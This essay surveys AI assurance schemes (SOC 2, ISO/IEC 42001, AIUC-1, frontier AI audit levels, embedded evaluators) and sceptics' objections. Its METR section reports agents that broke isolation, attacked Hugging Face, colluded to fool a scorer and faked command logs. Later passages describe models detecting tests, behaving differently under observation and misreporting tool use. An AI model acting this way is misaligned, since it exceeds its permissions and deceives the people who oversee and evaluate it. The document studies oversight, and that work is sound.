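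The vendor's management describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant examines them. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* explains that both management and the accountant use the criteria to evaluate the design of the controls and their operating effectiveness. A rule that two people must approve every change to a live system could be well designed even if staff ignored it for half the year. A "Type 1" report covers design at a single date. A "Type 2" report also covers how the controls operated over a period of months, so buyers generally ask for a Type 2.

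A SOC 2 audit produces a report with an accountant's signed opinion, not a certificate, although vendors often say that they are "SOC 2 certified". The buyer usually receives the report under a confidentiality agreement. The opinion can be qualified, meaning that the accountant found the controls satisfactory except in some stated respect. A vendor with a qualified opinion can still say that it "has a SOC 2 report", so the buyer has to read the report.

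SOC 2 has no accreditation body in the ISO sense, so an examiner's standing comes from an accountant's licence and the profession's own supervision. According to the blog of Agency, a compliance vendor, accounting firms that perform SOC 2 examinations must meet the AICPA's independence and ethics requirements and undergo peer review, in which other accountants check the quality of their work. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. The guidance is a sign of active supervision, but it may also reflect concerns about the quality of those engagements.

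SOC 2 does not yet have criteria specific to AI. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revised criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI topics in the draft, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants could adopt them earlier. A twelve-month review beginning on that date would end in December 2028, so some buyers might not see a report under the new criteria until 2029.

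Even then, the effect may be weaker than the list of topics suggests, because the AICPA proposes to add them as "points of focus", which help a vendor and its auditor judge whether a criterion has been met. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, written about an earlier revision, explains that a company's controls need not address every point of focus, as long as they materially meet the criteria. The AICPA took a similar approach in 2022, when it updated the points of focus for new technological threats and left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). If the AICPA keeps to this approach, a vendor could receive a clean opinion under the 2027 criteria without a specific control for each AI risk on the list.

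Accountants can examine AI without waiting for SOC 2 to change. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, practitioners describe evaluating AI systems against other published frameworks and presenting the results in the style of a SOC report. A buyer offered such a report should check the criteria first, because the format will look familiar even if the criteria are poor.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent itself

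The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as an attempt to certify the product. The start-up came out of stealth that July with $15 million from investors and, according to Fortune (2025), a plan to build insurance, audit and certification for agents. The consortium behind the standard is made up of security executives, mostly from large companies, and AIUC also worked with organisations including MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance.

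AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data protection. For certification, an auditor reviews the AI agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial prompts to test its safeguards. In an unusual division of labour, Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, collects evidence and reports on it, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). AIUC retests the agent every quarter between annual audits.

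In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an agent platform it had built, had gone through more than 900 technical tests for its certificate. The tests covered invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), among other problems. Sensiba, which also audits against AIUC-1, mentions thousands of adversarial prompts. The two figures may count different things, since a single test can use several prompts.

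Nine hundred tests is a lot for an ordinary audit, but an agent that passes them all could still fail against other attacks. If the tests were a random sample of the attacks it would ever face, the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, would be about 0.0033, or one attack in 300 (from solving (1 − p)^900 = 0.05). Real attackers don't choose at random, and they change their methods once they learn what a safeguard blocks, which is a good reason for the quarterly retests.

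AIUC-1 therefore gives a buyer evidence about how a particular agent behaved, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't. Its weakness is in how the auditors are accredited. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC accredits them itself, so AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority. "Accredited" means very different things in the two schemes. ANAB did not write ISO/IEC 42001 and does not issue certificates to AI companies, whereas AIUC writes the criteria, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass.

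AIUC does supervise its auditors. Sensiba (2026) reports that it gained full accreditation in November 2026 after a "witness audit", in which AIUC scrutinised its first AIUC-1 assessment, of Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. AIUC can presumably withdraw its approval from an auditor that does poor work, but no accreditation body oversees AIUC to identify flaws in its own tests. By the principles that Desai and other assurance firms set out, AIUC-1 examines the more relevant subject but has the weaker oversight, and a buyer has to decide which matters more for the purchase.

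Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data it can use during the audit. He adds that vendors can meet some of the controls on safety and effects on society, which call for more judgement, with documents alone. Only part of what the certificate covers may therefore have been tested.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
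|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | An organisation's AI management system | A service provider's controls over its information systems | A particular AI agent and its safeguards |
| **Who writes the criteria** | ISO and the IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| **Who examines** | A certification body | A licensed, independent accountant | An auditor, with AIUC running the technical tests |
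| **Who approves the examiner** | An accreditation body such as ANAB | Licensing authorities, with peer review by other accountants | AIUC |
| **What the buyer receives** | A certificate with a stated scope | A report with a signed opinion | A certificate, and an auditor's report if the vendor shares it |
| **How often** | Usually yearly surveillance and renewal every three years | Usually a new report each year | Yearly audit and quarterly retests |

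### Accountants and AIUC join forces

On 19 October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC had formed a partnership to combine their schemes. The two organizations call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. She considers it a promising step but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results without credible assessors.

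In principle, a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 complement each other. SOC 2 covers the company's general controls, such as who can change a live system, and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does when someone tries to misuse it. A buyer needs assurance about both, because an agent that resists every test prompt is still a risk if any employee can switch off its safeguards, and a company with excellent access controls may be running an agent that gives customer records to anyone who asks.

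Few buyers will come across the offering yet. The Journal of Accountancy says it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA's involvement brings in a profession with its own ethics rules and peer review, which may strengthen supervision of the accountants who take part. It is less clear that the AICPA's involvement changes anything for AIUC. Two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba still described AIUC as both the accrediting body for AIUC-1 and the party that carries out the technical evaluations.

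### What holders say about their certificates

Since June 2026, buyers have been able to look up AIUC-1 certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says the listing identifies providers that have "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, similarly claims that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The evidence behind such a certificate supports a narrower claim, that an agent met certain requirements and coped with certain attacks at the time of the audit and retests.

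KPMG worded its claim more carefully. It announced "independent validation of security, reliability and governance controls" for aIQ Capture, which makes clear that the certificate covers the controls on one platform, not any other AI the firm uses.

Sensiba, which is accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, says the standard governs how an organisation manages AI and does that well, but "does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards actually work", or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba has a commercial reason to mention this gap, because it also sells the AIUC-1 audits meant to fill it, but it is still describing the limits of its own product.

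## The case for deep audits by specialist evaluators

Sensiba warns about the agents that businesses buy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, raises a similar worry about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders can't check these companies' safety claims because the information needed to do so is confidential. Voters on Arena never see a more powerful model that a developer uses only internally, or the notes of a meeting at which managers decided that a test result was good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might see the notes, but would mainly check whether the developer had followed its procedures.

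Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which an outsider with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Suppose a developer claims that, before release, it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. The auditor would check that the tests took place and came out as described, and judge whether they were good enough.

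The proposal covers developers whose systems are no more than about a year behind the best, but not companies that only build products on someone else's model. A buyer of a customer-service chatbot would therefore learn about the maker of the underlying model but not about the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of the chatbot's vendor can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They add that one shared audit would spare thousands of buyers from each having to investigate the same developer, which few could do.

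### Why they would audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine a company's safest product while the company also runs research models, previews for partners and custom versions with weaker guardrails. Engineers can also change how the audited product behaves by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter, even if the model stays the same. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat contributes to the same harm once software chains its actions together. Finally, a company may guard its public service well and its research systems badly. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can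 run it without any of the company's filters.

They would therefore have a lead auditor combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Large training runs need a lot of hardware, so records of its use can reveal an undisclosed model. Governance covers who decides on a release and under what pressure, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the documents those people write.

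This is a better argument against relying on product tests than against certification, since ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also examine organisations. But Brundage and colleagues want the same examiner to connect the organisation's records to technical tests of what its models can do. Their proposal also makes the job much larger, and they concede that company-level auditing is hard to achieve in practice.

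### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit could take three weeks or several years, and a buyer should know which. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit supports.

AAL-1, "limited assurance", covers one system. The auditors have black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read the outputs. They can try several versions, read the model's written reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't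 call this an audit.

AAL-2, "moderate assurance", covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditors get grey-box access, which is a partial view of the models' internals. They also get samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe). They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Their conclusions rest mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can detect negligence and cherry-picked results.

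At AAL-3 ("high assurance"), auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They have white-box access, including to the weights, and they review major training runs and releases as they happen. Their conclusion should be very likely true, and they should catch most attempts at concealment. The developer can't pay them directly.

AAL-4, "very high assurance", applies when auditors assume that a well-funded company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, and think that countries such as the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

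| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already | Most of what the company says |
| **AAL-2** | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| **AAL-3** | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
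| **AAL-4** | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | That nobody has a wholly unknown way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They would like the leading companies to try out AAL-3 and later AAL-4, but they don't say who should eventually have to meet them.

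Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two recommended levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, to catch mistakes far more often than fraud, so a developer willing to lie could probably pass either one. Buyers would still gain something, because carelessness is probably more common than elaborate deceit. A vendor that advertised "a frontier AI audit" without giving the level would omit the most important fact about the audit.

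The higher levels have to withstand deception because developers have a strong commercial reason to release models quickly, and because auditors can analyse only what they know about. Testing one model, however carefully, cannot show that the company has disclosed all its others, and someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for computing power reduces this problem. If auditors can verify how a company used 98% of its computing power, any undisclosed training run must fit into the remaining 2%. A small model or a stolen copy could still go undetected, so Brundage and colleagues also want rewards for whistleblowers.

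The AI itself might also deceive auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By July, agents at OpenAI were looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

### What outside assessors are hired to do

Most outside assessments of frontier models are narrower than this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three functions in its report on third-party assessments.

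Assessors who do *confirmation* check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially where a result fell just below a danger threshold. They may review its methods, for instance by asking whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Or they may go through all the reasoning from test results to the claim that a model is safe, looking for unstated assumptions.

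For *robustness*, assessors use methods they choose to check the developer's conclusions, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. For *supplementation*, they provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal assessments. This makes them more like contractors than independent judges, and under ISO/IEC's definitions the work could well count as first-party.

None of the three functions has to produce a conclusion that a buyer can rely on. An outside team that attacks a model for two weeks and reports what worked has done a research evaluation rather than an audit, because nobody set criteria or took responsibility for a conclusion. A review of the developer's whole argument comes closest to an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. The Forum's report describes its members'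 current practices without setting standards, and it doesn't cover auditing. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so it is unsurprising that the report leaves the timing and depth of the work to developers.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in outside investigators during its own inquiry, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

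Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark's design had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, from 26 June to 13 July.

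The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They could not run the research model that was mainly responsible or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one. This is a small example of the completeness problem, and it turned out well because OpenAI cooperated.

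METR found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, though they acknowledge that better fakes would have been harder to spot.

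About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test. A buyer reading every public score for OpenAI's products would have learned nothing about the research model, so the incident illustrates why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the products on sale.

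The investigators left out much of what a buyer would want to know. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had itself argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes and judge whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries like this one would at least give the public some basic facts sooner.

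OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, although they stand by their findings. This admission makes the report easier to trust. It is also evidence that examiners who depend on a developer's invitation feel pressure even when the developer doesn't pay them.

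By the definitions above, this was a research investigation and not an audit. METR established a great deal about what happened, but it had no criteria for judging OpenAI's conduct and reached no verdict on it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further when he called on the industry to slow the advance of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the first step in his plan was to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

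Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying for the work and already had a joint business with Accenture. Talks with other evaluators were difficult. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

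On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms than this suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted text.

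Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A buyer who reads that Anthropic "works with independent evaluators" should therefore ask which evaluators these are and which tier they are in.

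METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR's staff can see how Anthropic works day to day, which is much more than AAL-1 requires, but at AAL-3 they could also see the architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work seems closer to what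 the Forum calls supplementation than to confirmation.

Zvi, a commentator on AI, approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This last gap is the most serious for a buyer because it leaves out most of what Brundage and colleagues mean by auditing an organisation. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

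Apollo's terms are more careful than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Too few people and too little access

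In response to Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell says banks get whole teams with decades of practice, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people who have to read everything a company's risk staff produce, and also design their own tests, will leave a lot unread.

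The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and the recent agreements support this. The same evaluator, METR, investigated the Hugging Face incident, has staff inside Anthropic and is about to assess a training run at OpenAI. Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for competitors, so the shortage of evaluators makes the access problem worse.

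Brundage and colleagues agree that there are too few good auditors. They warn that if customers and governments demand more audits than good auditors can carry out, the auditors will cut corners. They propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and subcontract parts of it to accounting firms, security testers and specialists in fields such as biology. They would also create a tiered accreditation programme and train academic researchers to take part in audits. The plan is sensible for the next few years, but it does little for a buyer choosing a model now.

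They also hope that automation will make audits cheaper, but METR's experience at OpenAI is a reason for caution. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many containing millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It took the investigators some time to notice errors in that analysis. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

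The other main objection is that developers decide what evaluators see. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which evaluators work without uniform rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access.

Developers do have secrets worth protecting. Thieves could steal a model's weights through an auditor's laptop, and a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone get around it. Brundage and colleagues answer that other industries already handle this problem. Companies planning a merger let outsiders study confidential records in "clean rooms", and AI auditors could similarly work on monitored devices or on the developer's premises. METR's staff have worked in roughly this way at both companies. For the most sensitive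 material, Brundage and colleagues are counting on cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else, but these are still too slow for large systems.

Secure rooms don't help if the developer refuses access. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company's claim. An auditor can do this only if there is a claim to judge. OpenAI's agreement with METR placed the company's safeguards outside the investigation, so METR had no grounds to count their exclusion against OpenAI.

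## The case that neither yet counts as assurance

An auditor with all the access that Brundage and colleagues ask for would still have to infer how a model will behave for customers from how it behaved in tests. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. Some also expect auditors who compete for clients to be lenient with them. The two objections are independent, and either problem would undermine an audit even if the other were solved.

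### Why a test result may not carry over

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test result is very informative about anything outside the test's settings.

Some of the best data on this come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well the company's safety tests had predicted the behaviour of its GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. One standard test, "Challenging Prompts", uses real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, this test had predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

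Another method got 92% on the same types of misbehaviour. The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. But this method greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, assuming nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well as this method.

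OpenAI's researchers were evaluating their own method, and the comparison with Challenging Prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Developers also use such prompts to find severe failures rather than to forecast how common they will be. The data leave out ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, the products a business is most likely to buy, so even the 92% may not hold for those buyers.

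The gap may exist partly because models can tell a test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and say which were tests. It flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one feature that helped it identify tests. In tests of whether the model behaves as intended, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

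*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggesting that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the cars to behave differently under test, but an AI model may learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

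Evaluators may not notice when this happens. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

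A clean result may also mean only that the test was too small. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance (0.999^520) of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Benchmarks also tend to contain many variations on the same few prompts, so 520 prompts give less evidence than 520 independent ones would. Kaur, who works in the research lab of a security firm, found that prompts in the benchmarks she studied resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' questions. A clean result on one kind of prompt sets no limit on the failure rate for another unless somebody can show that the two are connected.

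But Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety tests are worthless. A model that fails one prompt in 100 would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all of the same 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against common failures on prompts of that kind. The sceptics' argument is strongest for rare and catastrophic failures, which few buyers can risk discovering for themselves.

### From one model to many agents

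Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation, and she called the result "a mess".

Suppose a company buys a certified customer-service agent from one vendor and a certified payments agent from another, and connects them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input when run alone and still be unsafe together. In the proof, a system is unsafe if one of its agents ever requests to run a program from a dangerous set. The agents come in two families, and a pair makes such a request only if its members match, like a lock and its key. Testing one agent alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal which partner to avoid.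 The proof uses agents constructed for the purpose, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that, in experiments, changing the order in which agents acted changed their approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. That figure is for Llama 3B, a very small model, and the effect may differ in size in products on sale. Still, a buyer who rearranges a workflow after testing it has reason to test it again.

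*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, in the configuration the buyer will use, over many rounds of interaction. Some failures build up over time, and a question-and-answer test would miss them. Few outside examiners could do this for every customer, because each combination of agents exists only in the buyer's own setup.

### Scholl's argument about competing auditors

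Keller Scholl, the policy researcher who expects competing auditors to put speed and cost before safety, is attacking a specific proposal. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a nonprofit proposes that governments set safety standards, that licensed verifiers compete to check AI systems against them, and that AI companies opt in for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Scholl doesn't number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

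1. A developer that opts in chooses its own verifier.
2. Developers want an examination that is quick, cheap and undemanding.
3. Buyers won't reliably insist on a strict one, because some would rather have more features and they don't bear the full cost of the risks.
4. A strict verifier loses clients at once, while a lenient one faces penalties that come late and are too small to threaten it.

He concludes that verifiers will do the minimum the government requires, as fast and as cheaply as they can, and that their approval will give the public a false sense of safety.

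The first premise describes how the scheme would work, and a legislature could change it. The other three are empirical. The second is easy to believe, although a developer with a reputation to protect may sometimes want a demanding examiner. Scholl says only that "some AI buyers" might act as the third describes. That premise is probably least true of buyers who would pay for a failure themselves, such as a bank that would have to refund its customers.

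For the fourth, he points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash and to the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were fined $745,000. As a counterexample, he mentions Arthur Andersen, whose clients left after the collapse of Enron, which it had audited. Scholl thinks this is less likely to happen now because governments don't want to lose another large accounting firm. It is still unclear how severe the penalties for AI verifiers would be.

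His argument also mixes two kinds of leniency. A verifier that does no more than the law requires is a problem only if the law requires too little, which the government could fix by raising the standard. It is worse if a verifier passes systems that fall short of the standard, because raising it wouldn't help. Someone would have to check the verifier's work and revoke its licence. The rating agencies are an example of the second kind, so they support a stronger conclusion than the one about minimum standards.

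Assigning verifiers to developers at random would remove the first premise. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive verifiers to invent better tests. This is a good reply to Fathom, which wants a competitive market, but it is not an objection to random assignment itself, since a government could assign the verifiers and pay for research into better tests separately.

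Examiners face pressure from limited time and access as well as from fees. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said it got four of the five business days it had agreed with OpenAI for testing the Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a model and soon reach its usage limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

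Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more time and access but risks compromising their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

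### What the sceptics would accept

Scholl's article proposes no alternatives, but other sceptics have. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be, so that developers can't dictate the terms. Reuel told NPR that government agencies, academics and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. A government tester doesn't need to attract clients, which answers most of Scholl's argument. Government testing would do much less to answer the scientific argument, since a model can detect a government's test as easily as a company's.

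A more radical position is to limit what companies may build or release. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluations require evaluators to show that a system is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. The author would ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Commenters replied that a law restricting AI companies needs somebody able to enforce it, so having evaluators already at work makes such a law easier to pass.

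A buyer can apply some milder limits without waiting for a law. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries on the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions that a claim covers, and evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries. An agent that only answers questions about delivery dates is much easier to test than one that can do anything a customer asks.

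Others would keep using test results but treat every one as provisional. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a single study informs people about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. The ControlAI adviser quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'". A buyer who takes this view would keep checking the system while it is in use. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt cautions that random samples of real use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems, so such sampling would have to supplement testing before release.

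### When an imperfect check makes things worse

Defenders of outside checks accept much of this but ask what the alternative is. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of the July hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he is also defending his own proposal. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls evaluations "the best tool we have" for understanding the risks. Despite his doubts, Mallen thinks evaluations have produced strong evidence that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal.

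Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what the evaluator examined. This is right as long as unsafe systems are less likely to pass than safe ones. A buyer who gives a weak result only a little weight will, on average, choose better than one who has only the vendor's word.

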